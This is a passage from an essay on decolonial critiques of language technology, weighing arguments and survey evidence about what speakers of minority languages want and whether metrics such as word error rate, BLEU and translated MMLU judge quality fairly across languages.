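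Bird's best evidence about spelling comes from Kabulwarnamyo, a settlement of about fifty people in Arnhem Land. After a standard spelling for Kunwinjku arrived, people knew that there was a correct way to write their language and that they didn't know it, so writing risked shame. Bird instead asked eight people to guide him around the same 18 places and explain each one aloud, which they enjoyed partly because nobody had to write. The recordings total an hour and forty minutes and make sense only to someone standing in the right spot. By the usual measures the dataset is tiny and unusable, but it did what people there wanted by teaching newcomers about the place and sending them back to local people with questions.

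The other four assumptions are about machines:

- Language technology has to simulate human conversation.
- Communication works like a noisy telephone line, with a message that goes in at one end and that the listener must recover at the other.
- A technology can reach many languages only if it is the same for all.
- Enough rearranging of words will eventually arrive at meaning.

One of Bird's own mistakes illustrates his worry about meaning. He once asked Stuart Guymala, the ranger who was teaching him Kunwinjku, to do some language "work", and the other rangers burst out laughing. The verb he had used, *durkmiri*, covers ceremonial and physical labour, but not sitting with a notebook and a cup of tea. A word-for-word translator would have made the same mistake.

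Some of the ten assumptions are more dubious than others. Bird's complaint about the assumption that everyone speaks one language must be that products work as if it were true, since no developer believes it. Some communities share assumptions that he rejects. Lorna Williams's people, for example, chose to write their language and were glad to print schoolbooks in it. His claim about meaning has held up worst, because models trained mainly on text now do far more in the large institutional languages than he allowed for. It is still a fair worry for a language with few texts and many words specific to one landscape.

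The assumption about scale matters most for anyone who wants a single objective, and is also the easiest to drop. Several researchers Cooper's team interviewed proposed building a template with one community and letting others adapt it.

### How to question a utility function

Cooper and colleagues find three strategies for researchers in the decolonial literature: asking whose interests NLP serves, questioning whether its values are universal, and examining who holds power in its projects. The call to question utility functions is part of the second strategy. It is one sentence long and doesn't explain how to do this, and it could mean anything from a small correction to a change in what developers may do at all.

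The smallest change would keep the test score but adjust how much it counts for each community. Someone could ask the people of the river valley and their neighbours how much they value better translation, and perhaps learn that it matters ten times as much to the neighbours. The calculation of M_τ would then proceed as before, with better numbers.

A larger change would bring in things that the score leaves out. Suppose people in the valley judge a chatbot like this:

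utility = accuracy − 3 × (share of visits to grandparents lost)

If a new version raises accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 but reduces visits by a tenth, M_τ goes up while utility falls by 0.1. The weight of 3 on visits has to come from people in the valley, because no benchmark contains it.

The most radical change is to hold that some things cannot be traded for accuracy. If certain stories belong to one family, no gain in translation quality makes up for using them without the family's permission. Philosophers call such a rule a side constraint, which limits what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal rather than adding another quantity to weigh within it. A shared objective is still possible under this rule, provided that developers pursue it only where they have permission.

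### The argument in steps

None of these critics sets out the argument as a list of premises, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Language tools embody aims.
2. The aims embodied in today's most widely used tools come from a few communities.
3. Some other communities have different aims.
4. Applying the aims of those few to everyone overrides the aims of the others.
5. Overriding a community's aims without its consent is unjust.
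6. So it is unjust to build the same tools to the same aims for everyone, if some communities have different aims and have not consented.

The first three premises are empirical and the fifth is moral. The fourth is partly empirical and partly moral, because it depends on what tools do to people and on what should count as overriding someone.

Tools do embody aims, but some embody very little. People can use the same keyboard to type a prayer, an insult or a letter refusing a research project. A chatbot embodies much more, because its developers trained it on raters' preferences. People also use tools for purposes their designers never intended. Held and colleagues mention *jugaad* in India and *gambiarra* in Brazil, both names for making do with whatever is available.

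The figures on authorship support the second premise only indirectly, because an institution's location does not show what its researchers aim to do. There are also counterexamples, such as Masakhane, a network of African researchers who build technology for African languages and set their own goals.

The third premise requires only that a few communities differ, and Bird's fieldwork describes at least one that does. It is less clear how common such differences are. Held and colleagues warn against assuming that colonised peoples all want the same thing, and most of the 17 researchers Cooper's team interviewed were not Indigenous.

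The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because people in the valley can leave an unwanted translator alone. It becomes true when something more happens:

- A developer may take recordings or stories without permission.
- A tool may change the language even for those who avoid it, as standard spelling did in Kabulwarnamyo.
- Money may follow the standard aims and leave little for others. Bird cites work by Patsy Ngalu Bedford and Siobhan Casson in north-western Australia, who found that communities wanted support for one set of language activities while national funders and linguists favoured another.

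Where nothing like this happens, the argument has no force against a developer who simply puts an app in a shop.

The moral premise is too broad. A neighbouring people's radio station might draw the valley's teenagers away from their language, yet it does not need the valley's consent to broadcast. The premise is far more convincing when an outsider takes what belongs to a community or acts in its name, especially where earlier outsiders did so by force. It also assumes that somebody can consent for the community. Bird concedes that no community is unanimous. Who may speak for a community is a legal question as well as a moral one.

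With both premises narrowed in this way, the argument holds. It is unjust to pursue aims that people have not accepted by taking their language data, reshaping their language or using up money meant for it. The argument shows that some common practices are unjust, but not that it is unjust to score translations by the same rule in 200 languages.

### The universal value inside the critique

The critique's moral premise, self-determination, applies to every community, so it is itself a universal value. Bird quotes with approval a call for ethical premises "that value diversity over universality", which also applies to everyone. If universal values are a Western imposition, self-determination seems to be one too. Critics who make an exception for it need to explain why they don't make one for honesty or the welfare of children.

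The objection succeeds against the claim that no values are universal, but the founding texts do not contain it. Quijano criticises Europe for passing off "a provincialism as universalism". He hopes for another kind of rationality that "may legitimately pretend to some universality", and he ends by arguing that all peoples should be free to choose between cultures and to criticise, change and exchange them.

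A critic who gives this answer accepts one universal value, and so can no longer reject others merely for being universal. It is also hard to defend self-determination as a special case that settles who decides and leaves open what they decide. Quijano wants people to choose "individually or collectively", and individual and collective choices can conflict. Suppose a teenager in the valley wants a chatbot in her own language and the elders have refused one. Settling the dispute requires ranking one person's freedom against the community's, and cultures differ on that moral question.

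### Césaire's universal and moral relativism

Moral relativism, the view that moral claims are true only relative to a culture, would defeat the decolonial case. If the developers' culture holds that knowledge should be open to all, a relativist can say only that taking the recordings was right by the developers' standards and wrong by the valley's. But the critic wants to say that the developers acted wrongly, whatever their own culture holds.

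Grosfoguel rejects both a relativism in which "everything goes" and the idea that whatever an oppressed person says must be right. His alternative comes from Aimé Césaire, a poet and politician from Martinique. Césaire's letter resigning from the French Communist Party in the 1950s describes two ways to lose oneself: "walled-in segregation in the particular" and dissolution into the universal. He wanted a universal "rich with all that is particular".

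Grosfoguel argues that universal principles should come from a conversation between peoples who meet as equals, never from one side that has settled them in advance. His example is the Zapatistas, an Indigenous movement in southern Mexico, who describe their politics as "walking while asking questions". They set out to build a programme from the demands they heard instead of recruiting people to one they had already written.

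He admits that peoples do not yet meet as equals. Until they do, he proposes a "negative universality", in which they jointly oppose patriarchy, capitalism, colonialism and imperialism without adopting a shared solution. In language technology, that might mean a rule everywhere against taking a people's recordings without permission, while each community decides whether to have a translator, a talking map or nothing.

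This is a coherent alternative to both relativism and a single blueprint, but Grosfoguel's version has problems. He would seek conversation with people who share at least two of his four oppositions. Al-Qaeda says it opposes colonialism and imperialism, so it would qualify under this rule, although he names it as a group to leave out. He also decides on the four oppositions before the conversation starts, which is what he criticises others for doing.

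Schwartz comes closer to relativism by asking researchers to accept Indigenous philosophies of science as "equally valid". Grosfoguel would agree if this means that these philosophies deserve an equal hearing. But if it means that two contradictory claims about the same fact can both be true, researchers can reject it and still carry out all four duties.

### Where an idea comes from

Held and colleagues trace the emphasis on benchmarks in NLP partly to competitions around 1990, which the US military research agency DARPA encouraged its grantees to attend. This history does not show that benchmarks give wrong results for Igbo. Rejecting a claim because of its origin is the genetic fallacy, and describing methods as "Western" or "colonial" makes this mistake easier to commit.

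The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu had a way to avoid the fallacy. *A decolonisation that dare not speak its name* (Hull, 2023) explains that he wanted philosophers to find where colonial rule had replaced an older idea with a new one, and then to choose between the two on "independent grounds". This procedure could lead to choosing the foreign idea. Wiredu preferred an updated form of precolonial government by consensus to multiparty majority rule because he thought only consensus respected everyone's right to representation in decisions, not because consensus was African.

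On this approach, an objective's colonial origin is a reason to re-examine it, and a good one if the people affected had no say at the time, because nobody has yet heard their objections. Origin also matters more for aims than for facts. Who wrote a test doesn't affect whether a speech recogniser got a word wrong, but whether a community should give up something else for fewer errors depends a good deal on whether accuracy is its own aim or somebody else's.

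Grosfoguel is less careful than Wiredu when he calls abstract universalism inherently racist because Kant and Hegel excluded most of humanity from reason. Kant was wrong about who can reason, but we can correct that error by applying his account of reason to everyone, while still holding that some of it is true of all people.

### Táíwò and African agency

Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, a professor of African political thought at Cornell, thinks that much talk of decolonisation insults the people it claims to defend. His book *Against Decolonisation* (2022) supports decolonisation in its original sense, a colony becoming self-governing. He opposes the further demand that former colonies give up every idea and institution with "even the slightest whiff of the colonial past" (quoted in Nyamnjoh, 2024). He argues that this demand denies that Africans can take ideas from anywhere and make them their own. Táíwò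 has experienced this himself, since Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni, a prominent decolonial scholar, has described him as enchanted by "Euro-modernity".

Táíwò also disputes the history. He says in Times Higher Education's *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* that a Christian movement led by African returnees brought modernity to West Africa, and that colonialism then "subverted" it. Hull gives the example of the Fante Confederation of 1871, in which educated West Africans embraced liberal democracy before British rule began. The British pushed such people aside and governed through chiefs picked for obedience, who applied "traditional" laws that many people had long regarded as obsolete. Táíwò calls this freezing of custom "sociocryonics".

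His history raises a problem for the remedies that critics in NLP propose. Schwartz wants researchers to answer to a community's governing bodies, and Cooper and colleagues advise working through representative organisations. If colonial officials created or remade such a body, deferring to it could prolong the colonial power that researchers want to end. Both proposals concern Indigenous peoples, many of them in settler states such as Australia, where these bodies often have a different history. Researchers would still need to check how a particular body came about.

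Hull and Nyamnjoh both reply that Táíwò picks the wrong opponents. Táíwò argues at length against Wiredu, who judged ideas by their merits and would have agreed with much of Táíwò's book. But both critics accept that some people do hold the view he attacks. Hull finds it in Ndlovu-Gatsheni and in Mignolo's call for "disengaging and delinking from Western epistemology". The reviewer in African Arguments' *Is it time to abandon decolonisation?* has met people who say that Africans should renounce "English" names because such names are a sign of a colonised mind.

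Grosfoguel is harder to classify. In *Decolonizing Post-Colonial Studies and Paradigms of Political Economy*, he asks how to get beyond Eurocentric modernity "without throwing away the best of modernity", which Táíwò could accept. But he also writes that the system succeeds by making those at the bottom think like those at the top. If that is true, he can count any African who disagrees with him as further proof that he is right.

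The critics in NLP mostly avoid this trap. Held and colleagues praise Masakhane and similar groups for making the technology their own. Bird says that Indigenous people are free to abandon their languages, which is incompatible with valuing authenticity above choice. When the African scholar wanted a translation app for his friend in Switzerland, Bird questioned whether the app would work but did not suggest that the wish was colonial.

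Bird's general advice, to build translation tools for contact languages and not for local ones, is more open to Táíwò's charge. It may be a sensible default for developers who haven't consulted any speakers, but as a rule it would deny people a choice just as much as requiring a translator for every language would. A community might hear all of Bird's reasons and still want a translator, and only the speakers can tell us how often that happens.

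## What do speakers of different languages want from technology?

Most researchers who have asked speakers what they want from language technology did so online and through their own contacts. Their respondents are therefore better connected than their neighbours, and probably keener on the technology. Even so, their answers differ enough to test the claim that communities want different things.

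### Indonesian languages and German dialects

Indonesians speak more than 700 local languages alongside the national language, Indonesian. In late 2024, Al Kautsar, Susanto and colleagues asked speakers of 70 of these local languages which tools mattered for their language, and published the answers in *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (2025). The team sent an online form through its professional networks to teachers, universities, journalists and local-language groups, and offered a prize draw. Of the 811 valid responses, 677 came from people who had been to university.

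Respondents rated each tool from "not important" to "very important", and the team converted the ratings into a score from 0 to 1. Search engines scored highest, at 0.86, followed by translation at 0.77. Grammar checkers, synthetic speech, speech recognition and digital assistants all scored between 0.66 and 0.70. An answer of "important" is worth 0.67, so on average respondents rated even the lowest-scoring tool about "important". Translation's second place is less certain because its question had a different format. Respondents ticked the ways translation might matter to them. A single tick counted as "important", and there was no "not very important" option.

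Speakers of German dialects were less enthusiastic about language technology. In *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?*, Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues (2024) surveyed 327 speakers of dialects and regional languages related to German, mostly in Germany, Switzerland and Austria. They recruited respondents in 2023 through word of mouth, social media, mailing lists, and dialect and heritage societies. About a third of respondents were actively helping to keep their dialect alive.

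| Possible tool | Share who thought it useful |
|---|---|
| Voice assistant that understands dialect | 71% |
| Transcription of spoken dialect into Standard German | 61% |
| Transcription of spoken dialect into written dialect | 58% |
| Chatbot that understands dialect | 52% |
| Translation from dialect into Standard German | 52% |
| Voice assistant that answers in dialect | 48% |
| Software that reads dialect aloud | 47% |
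| Search engine that accepts dialect | 43% |
| Chatbot that answers in dialect | 34% |
| Spelling or grammar checker | 25% |
| Translation from dialect into a foreign language | 25% |

People wanted machines to understand their dialect more than they wanted machines to produce it. Several worried that a machine's version would not match the way they speak. No tool had nearly unanimous support or opposition. Dialect speakers had no shared view of search engines, with 43 per cent in favour and 43 per cent against. Activists were more enthusiastic than other respondents, but excluding them barely changes the ranking of the tools.

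The dialect speakers' answers also gave mixed support to the forecast made at the 2019 Paris conference that languages without technology would fall out of use. About 54 per cent thought that more technology would make their dialect more attractive to young people, but only 31 per cent said they would use the dialect more themselves.

Both surveys had people rate each tool separately, so nobody had to choose between a spellchecker and, say, another hour of teaching. The ratings show which tools people would welcome but not how much they would give up to get them, which anyone building a utility function from the ratings would need to know.

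### The trouble with spellcheckers

The clearest disagreement is about spelling and grammar checkers, which 59 per cent of the German dialect speakers opposed. Some said they spell words the way people in their area pronounce them and did not want software to change this to an arbitrary standard. Speakers of Low German, a regional language of northern Germany with several proposed spelling systems, were more favourable. The Swiss, who mostly speak dialect but write Standard German, were less so.

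Speakers of creoles, languages that grew out of contact between speakers of several others, are similarly divided. For *What a Creole Wants, What a Creole Needs*, Lent, Ogueji and colleagues (2022) talked to experts and surveyed 37 creole speakers found on Twitter and Reddit. Haitian Kreyol has had a language academy since 2014, and many of its speakers want a standard. They mostly welcomed spellcheckers. Nigerian Pidgin speakers did not, because they enjoy the variety in their language and thought a checker would restrict it. The survey had few respondents for each language, so these findings depend on a handful of speakers and the experts consulted.

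In larger surveys summarised by Blaschke and colleagues, however, more of the roughly 1,300 speakers of Basque, Breton, Karelian and Sardinian thought spellcheckers desirable than not. Popular Science reports on a team that consulted African-language leaders and recommended spellcheckers, dictionaries and keyboards.

The questionnaire does not show how much the German opponents of spellcheckers would mind having one. Its scale ran from "not useful" to "useful", so it could not distinguish people who would ignore a tool from people who thought it would do damage.

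### Demand for the same tools as everyone else

Some of the people asking most insistently for standard tools speak languages that colonial rule pushed aside. The best-known case is Masakhane, a network of African language researchers. In *Reframing Impact*, Chenai Chair (2026) recalls that its members wanted to see their own languages represented and had met people who doubted that anyone could write about African languages at all. The network's African Languages Hub now builds data and models for speech recognition, synthetic speech and translation, according to Gwadabe and Taban's *From Data to Impact*. Companies already make these products for English, but Masakhane differs from them in who does the work and who chooses it. In AI4D's *The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI*, a member of the Hub warns of a two-tier system in which English speakers get good tools and everyone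 else goes without.

Irish speakers make a similar case. An essay on the website of the broadcaster RTÉ traces the language's poor technology to its suppression under English rule, and argues that Irish speakers should not lag behind while English speakers use AI to hurry through their paperwork. It also warns that faulty AI text could degrade the Irish that people learn. Údarás na Gaeltachta, the state agency for Ireland's Irish-speaking districts, sets three priorities in its *AI na Gaeilge Gap Analysis and Stakeholder Insights Report* (2026): voice chatbots for public services, a conversational assistant for speakers of all abilities, and spoken teaching tools. The agency's chief executive told The Journal that demand was clear, citing a workshop with representatives of more than forty state bodies.

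State bodies can say which services they would like to offer in Irish, but not how many people would use them. A survey like *The Irish Language Attitudes Survey 2025* (Flynn and Ó Murchadha, 2026) would be a much better way to find out. It drew random samples of 1,000 adults in the Republic and 498 in Northern Ireland, and asked about their ability in Irish, their use of it and their attitudes to it, but not about tools. Adding a few questions about tools would be more useful than holding another workshop, although the survey would still reach few of the people with the greatest stake. The Republic's census found that about 1 per cent of people use Irish daily outside education, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them.

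In *Building Better*, Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad (2024) surveyed 81 researchers and practitioners who work on languages with little data, covering over 70 languages in all. They recruited participants in mid-2024 through social media, mailing lists and direct emails. Of those who wanted to build technology, 60 per cent wanted to do so for their own language and 38 per cent for as many languages as possible. Among the many who had taken up the work because existing tools fell short, 54 per cent complained that the tools did not fit users' needs, and the same share complained that they performed badly.

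The specialists surveyed consider poor fit as common a problem as poor quality, but they chose their complaints from a list the survey team wrote. A researcher who speaks a language may also be mistaken about what a market trader who speaks it needs.

### Teaching, archives or nothing at all

In 2022 and 2023, Cooper and colleagues interviewed 17 researchers who worked in or with Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander communities. The team began with people it knew, who had published on language technology, and asked them to suggest others. Most interviewees said that the communities they worked with wanted technology mainly to pass on their culture through language. Several asked for better ways to search archives, especially sound recordings. "Apps and websites are disposable," said one, who wanted projects to store their data in a format that would last. Others wanted tools for Aboriginal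 sign languages.

Most of these 17 people were not Indigenous, and none came from a Torres Strait Islander community. They had chosen to work on language projects, and their answers are second-hand reports of what communities want. *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (Mager, Mager and colleagues, 2023) has more direct evidence, from interviews with community leaders, teachers and language activists. It concludes that speakers need to take part in research on translating their languages, though leaders and activists may not be typical speakers either.

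Some people want no technology for their language. In the Indonesian survey, the 17 speakers of languages close to extinction scored grammar checkers 35 per cent lower than respondents as a whole did, and translation 21 per cent lower, but valued search engines as highly as everyone else. These differences are uncertain because one person changing their answer could move a score by as much as 0.06. The 196 speakers of less severely endangered languages gave every tool a higher score than average.

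Al Kautsar and colleagues suggest that speakers of dying languages have a limited understanding of the state of their languages. To explore this, they interviewed a government official in charge of reviving languages, who mentioned Beilel. Only five pairs of siblings remain in the Beilel community, and they barely understand the language. They have turned down the government's offers to revive it and mostly speak Kabola, a neighbouring language. The researchers conclude that developers must build tools before people lose interest.

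That may be good advice for other languages, but it rests on an odd reading of this case. The account comes from an official whose job is to promote revival, not from the ten siblings. It would fit equally well if the siblings fully understood their situation and had other priorities.

Questionnaires are a poor way to find people who want nothing from language technology, because they have little reason to fill one in. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* explains that many Indigenous Australians find direct questions awkward or offensive, and may say yes to an outsider even when they haven't fully understood the question. Linguists call this "gratuitous concurrence". A survey could record enthusiasm that respondents don't feel, so researchers often prefer "yarning", an Indigenous form of conversation and storytelling.

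### Values or circumstances?

Much of the difference in what language communities want from technology comes from their circumstances, though critics of universal design often treat any such difference as one of values. For example, if people in a river valley turn down a translation app because they have no phone signal, a new mast could change their minds. It could not if their reason is that they want teenagers to ask their grandparents instead.

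In the creole study, the most important of these circumstances is a shared second language. Few Haitians speak French, so Haitians use Kreyol for most of daily life and want technology for it. Nearly all speakers of Hawaiian Pidgin are fluent in English, and both speakers and experts had trouble thinking of a reason to build technology for Pidgin. Someone in Hawaii who spoke only Pidgin would presumably want much the same technology as someone in Haiti.

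Nearly all Irish speakers also know English, so they don't need Irish-language tools to use public services. There is still a campaign for these tools because speakers want to use the services in Irish, which matters to them for its own sake. This suggests that language communities differ in their values, or at least in how strongly they hold them.

Other cases are harder to classify. Many speakers of Papiamento, a creole of the southern Caribbean, and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, are also fluent in a more prestigious language. Papiamento has official recognition in Aruba, while officials in Singapore have campaigned against Singlish. Lent and colleagues think that Papiamento speakers are more likely to welcome technology, and that Singlish speakers need it mainly for informal conversation. A language's status is a circumstance, but it also influences what speakers think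 the language is good for. Someone who grew up hearing that Singlish is bad English may not ask for a Singlish chatbot, and a survey would record this as a lack of interest. Quijano's worry that domination shapes people's wishes applies here.

Familiarity and internet access may also affect what people say they want. The 169 Indonesians who did not know digital assistants scored them 23 per cent below the average. They might like assistants once they had tried one, or they might never have tried one because they saw no use for it. Many Aboriginal communities struggle to get a reliable and affordable internet connection, which may be part of the reason for wanting a durable archive rather than an app.

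Spelling is the best candidate for a real difference in values. The German dialect speakers who responded to the survey can read, write and get online, and 66 per cent of them write in dialect at least occasionally, but 65 per cent oppose a standard spelling for it. Better schools or faster internet would not obviously change their minds, since many of them like that dialect varies from place to place.

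These studies are better evidence of different circumstances than of different values. Either difference is a problem for a developer who wants to add up gains across languages. A translator is worth more in Haiti than in Hawaii even if people in both places have the same values. But circumstances change, so a community that has no use for a tool today may want it in ten years.

### Bird's proposal: build for contact languages

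Bird advises building speech recognition and translation for contact languages because people already use these as second languages with banks, clinics and officials. Developers could often adapt an existing system for the language's standard form. If the aim is to reach all people, Bird writes, "we need look no further than the 500 institutional languages in all their varieties".

He would treat local languages differently, with tools that bring people together instead of replacing one of them. One idea is an app for newcomers that detects where they are and how much of the language they know, and suggests words that might be useful there. Another is translation between neighbouring languages whose speakers share a landscape and a way of life, and so have words for many of the same things. He expects ordinary translation to work badly for local languages because there is so little text,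 and predicts that companies will then tell the speakers to hand over more data.

There is some demand for what he proposes. Speakers of Hawaiian Pidgin complained that navigation apps handle their accent poorly and cannot pronounce local street names. Some creole speakers would rather have developers fix the existing English system than build a separate one for their creole. Some researchers in Cooper's study likewise stressed the importance of Aboriginal English, Kriol and Torres Strait Creole, because many communities need these languages for work, school and health care.

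The most detailed test case is Australian Aboriginal English, which about 80 per cent of the country's First Nations people speak. Google and the University of Western Australia are working to improve speech recognition for it. Possible benefits include easier dictation, better captions, and bank and government phone lines that recognise what callers say. Recognition errors can also harm speakers, because people from minorities may blame themselves when the software gets their words wrong, whereas speakers of mainstream English tend to blame the machine.

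But this project cannot show that speakers want the technology. The project team, which includes Aboriginal researchers, admits that too little research exists on what speakers need, and that Google set the goal. The team asks whether some people would rather switch to standard Australian English when they talk to a machine. Stuart Guymala, the ranger who taught Bird Kunwinjku, had a similar preference. He wanted to learn to give guided tours in English, and asked Bird to model one in standard Australian English because Aboriginal English has less prestige.

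Aboriginal English also fits poorly into Bird's distinction. In southern Australia, where few people still speak an ancestral language, Aboriginal people use it among themselves as well as with outsiders, and it is an important part of their identity. Its "heaviest" forms are close to Kriol, and someone who knows only standard English can barely follow them, so adapting an English system may not be enough. As with the German dialects, a device that understands Aboriginal English is easier to accept than one that speaks it. The project team fears that an assistant that sounded Indigenous and took orders from everyone would repeat an old racial pattern of servitude.

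The stronger objection to Bird's plan is that it would withhold tools from people who want them, and the Indonesian survey supports this objection. The survey was in Indonesian, so every respondent could read the main contact language. They most often requested translation from a regional language into Indonesian, followed by the reverse, although by Bird's reasoning they should have had little use for translation involving their local language. Respondents who speak Bugis, which has about four million speakers but less than ten megabytes of training text, strongly favoured building such tools. Respondents may have been thinking of older relatives or their language's standing rather than their own needs, but those would still be reasons to want the tools.

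Bird and Masakhane disagree less about African languages than they seem to. Gwadabe and Taban count nearly a billion speakers of roughly 50 major languages in Africa. Many of these, such as Swahili and Yorùbá, are institutional languages by Bird's definition, so he and Masakhane would both build technology for them. They could disagree about the 2,000 or more other languages that Masakhane hopes to reach.

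Bird's division fits Hawaiian Pidgin, and it fits Kunwinjku, where nobody asked for translation in years of shared work. But a developer who applied it to threatened languages in Indonesia would leave out the group that rated the tools highest.

### What researchers claim on speakers' behalf

Many papers promise benefits to a community without evidence of what its members want. Nedjma Ousidhoum, who led the survey of practitioners, later worked with Zambare and Abdalla to audit 100 papers on multilingual technology or languages with little data. Their *Beyond Good Intentions* (2026) compares what those papers said they would achieve with the evidence they offered. About 55 per cent of the papers aimed to serve a particular community and 48 per cent to reduce inequality. The auditors found that 11 per cent made unsupported claims to decolonise something or rescue a language, and that 14 per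 cent presented a technical tool as the answer to a social or political problem, such as regional tensions, without showing how it would help.

These percentages are not reliable estimates for the whole field. The auditors started with well-known papers and then searched for terms such as "revival" and "decolonization", which probably turned up more grand claims than usual. They read mainly abstracts and introductions, where authors tend to make their most ambitious claims. And because they put decolonisation and rescue in one category, the 11 per cent cannot be used to tell whether critics of the universal approach exaggerate more or less than its supporters.

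They also compared ten of these papers with ten on English, Chinese or other well-served languages, matched by task. The papers on neglected languages more often included promises of benefits such as disaster relief or an end to illiteracy, even when their main contribution was a new benchmark. This small comparison suggests that researchers feel they need a grander reason to work on a neglected language such as Igbo than on English. The auditors think reviewers may be partly to blame, because they expect more justification for work on languages other than English.

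The auditors warn that researchers who belong to a community do not necessarily know what the rest of it prefers, since people who share a language differ in age, income, schooling and access to technology. This warning applies to much of the evidence on what communities want. Chair's account, for example, is good evidence of what motivated Masakhane's members, but weak evidence of what a farmer who speaks one of their languages would choose. The auditors also object to papers that treat the lack of a dataset as proof that somebody needs it. They suggest asking whether anyone would make the same claim about a language like English or German, and if not, what justifies the difference.

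## Can quality be judged by the same criteria in every language?

A measure that works the same way in every language still depends on assumptions about those languages. Calculating a word error rate requires knowing how each word should be spelled. Translation scores need an existing human translation, and an exam translated from English still tests what its English-speaking writers thought worth knowing.

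### Spelling and word error rate

*Lenient Evaluation of Japanese Speech Recognition* (2023) points out that word error rate, despite its name, compares "spelled forms" rather than words. Suppose a transcriber writes "my passbook is in the blue catalogue" and the recogniser writes "my pass book is in the blue catalog". Both are correct, but the scoring program counts "pass" as a wrong word, "book" as an extra word and "catalog" as another wrong word. That makes three errors against the transcriber's seven words, an error rate of 43 per cent.

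English spelling varies so little that developers can usually ignore the variation. Spelling in Indian languages varies much more, especially in borrowed words and in where people divide long words. To find out how much this matters, Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, ran a speech recogniser called Canary on recordings in 22 languages. They asked experienced transcribers to correct its output, then compared the corrected versions with the original human transcripts. The two differed by 20.4 percentage points on average. Some of that difference came from human mistakes and unclear recordings, and people who start from a machine's transcript may leave too much of it unchanged.

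The team then had a language model list alternative spellings for the words in the test, and 61 native-speaking transcribers corrected the lists. When any accepted spelling counted as right, Canary's error rate fell by 6.3 points on average. Across all the recognisers tested, the error rate fell by 14.4 points in Tamil but only 5.3 in Marathi, so the ordinary measure had overstated errors much more in Tamil. It had also exaggerated differences between products. In Tamil, the gap between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the more accurate Canary shrank from 17.4 points to 4.3.

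Counting wrong letters instead of wrong words makes the problem smaller. *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation* (2024) compares pairs of valid spellings of the same spoken sentence in several languages and finds that the letter-based error rate is usually below 10 per cent, though it should be zero because both spellings are valid.

Word length distorts comparisons too. Bird cites a single Kunwinjku word that means "the children are playing". If a recogniser gets one sound in it wrong, the error rate for that sentence is 100 per cent, whereas one wrong word in the English version gives 25 per cent. A list of alternative spellings can't fix this, and making one requires people who write the language and are willing to say which spellings are acceptable. That would be a lot to ask in Kabulwarnamyo, the settlement where a new standard spelling made people ashamed to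 write.

### Translation and the reference text

Most automatic translation scores, including BLEU, measure overlap with a human translation, called the reference. *LingBench++* (2025) explains that chrF, another common score, counts the short strings of letters the two translations share. A good translation that uses different words from the reference loses points. *PaliBench* (2026), a test for the classical language of early Buddhist scripture, therefore uses several independent translations of each text, but few small languages have enough translators for this.

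The reference may also be in the wrong variety of the language. FLORES+, the most widely used set of test sentences for translation, had references for close relatives of the Xichangana, Nyanja and Sena spoken in Mozambique. *Measuring the Cost of Variety Conflation in Multilingual MT Evaluation* (2026) adds separate Mozambican references. But its translators worked from Portuguese, so phrasing and mistakes from the Portuguese may have carried over.

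For *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025), speakers of four languages checked FLORES+ and judged its translations to be worse than its makers report. They found many of the English sentences so specialised or so tied to one culture that they were hard to translate naturally, even into Japanese. Mock translations that only copied names from the English still got a noticeable score. Models trained on text from the language communities improved on realistic tests while their FLORES+ scores fell. Some of that improvement was to be expected, because models usually do best on text that resembles their training text. But a developer who looked only at FLORES+ would have rejected the better models.

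### Exams translated from English

MMLU is a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from anatomy to American history. Developers have translated it into dozens of languages and often report the results as a measure of how good a model is in each. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 people review 2,850 of the English questions, with at least three reviewers for each. The reviewers judged that 28 per cent required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that depended on a region, 84.9 per cent concerned North America or Europe. Of the culture labels, 86.5 per cent were Western, 1.1 per cent African and 0.7 per cent Indigenous. In one subject, "moral scenarios", candidates must apply the moral standards of the United States, so even a flawless Igbo translation would still test knowledge of American norms.

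Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models on the whole sample, then separately on the culture-bound and culture-free questions. Compared with the whole-sample ranking, the culture-free questions produced an average of 3.4 changes of rank and 3.7 shifts of position per language, while the culture-bound questions produced 5.7 changes of rank and 7.3 shifts of position.

Culture may explain only part of that difference. The culture-free questions make up 72 per cent of the sample, so a ranking based on them was bound to resemble the overall ranking. The two sets also differ in subject. The culture-bound set is 56 per cent humanities and 3 per cent science and mathematics, while the culture-free set is 10 per cent humanities and 45 per cent science and mathematics. A model that is good at history would move up on the culture-bound set whichever culture's history it tested. The audit is therefore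 better evidence of what the exam contains than of how much its content distorts rankings.

A more direct test is to compare a translated exam with one that local people wrote. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) did this in *Gold vs. Translation* with 29 models in five Nordic and Baltic languages. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 means two tests rank the models in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

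| Locally written test | Language | Agreement with translated MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| University entrance and professional licensing exams | Swedish | 0.89 |
| Secondary-school exams | Estonian | 0.88 |
| Questions from local exams | Lithuanian | 0.87 |
| Public broadcaster's quizzes | Norwegian | 0.85 |
| Citizenship and residence tests | Danish | 0.82 |
| Questions from local exams | Estonian | 0.72 |
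| Facts about Swedish people and events | Swedish | 0.51 |

At 0.89, the tests rank two models the same way about 19 times in 20. At 0.51, they do so about three times in four. Strong models do well on most tests, so the team also checked whether the translated score helped predict the local score after accounting for a model's size and its reading comprehension in the language. It clearly did for four of the seven local tests, including the Norwegian quizzes, which are full of local culture. It added nothing significant for the Swedish facts, but that was also the only test without multiple-choice answers, so its format may be partly responsible.

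Translated exams are thus better than their critics suggest, at least for choosing between models in northern Europe, where school subjects probably overlap with American ones more than they do in most of the world. Choosing requires only a ranking, but a ranking doesn't show whether a model's answers about Sweden are right, because two tests can rank 29 models identically even if every model fails one of them.

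### Tests written in the language

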